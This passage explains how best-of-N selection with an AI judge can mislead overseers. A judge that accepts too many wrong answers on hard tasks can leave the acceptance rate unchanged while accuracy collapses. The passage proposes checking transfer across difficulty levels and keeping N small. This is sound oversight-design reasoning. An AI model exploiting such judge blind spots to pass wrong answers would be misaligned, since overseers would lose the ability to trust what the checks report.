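If a judge accepts 80 percent of correct answers (T) and 20 percent of incorrect ones (F), and its overall acceptance rate is 26 percent, then 10 percent of all answers are correct (p), as are 31 percent of accepted answers. But if F is actually 25 percent on the hard tasks, p is under 2 percent, and only 6 percent of accepted answers are correct. The acceptance rate is the same in both cases, so the overseer would see nothing that distinguishes them.

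A developer can test how well the settings transfer by sorting labelled tasks by difficulty, choosing N and the threshold on the easier ones, and checking the results on the next level up. Completed research that the generator has never seen could supply the hardest level. If the settings fail to transfer between levels that people can check, there is no reason to trust them on tasks that people can't check. If they do transfer, that supports using them on slightly harder tasks, though a new kind of error could still appear on tasks beyond everyone's ability.

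When nobody can check the answers, it is safer to use a smaller number of samples, N, than results on easy tasks suggest. Best-of-4 can make any kind of error at most four times as common as in the generator's unselected output, whatever the judge's blind spots. This limit requires no labels, but it is reassuring only if the unselected output is already safe enough to use.
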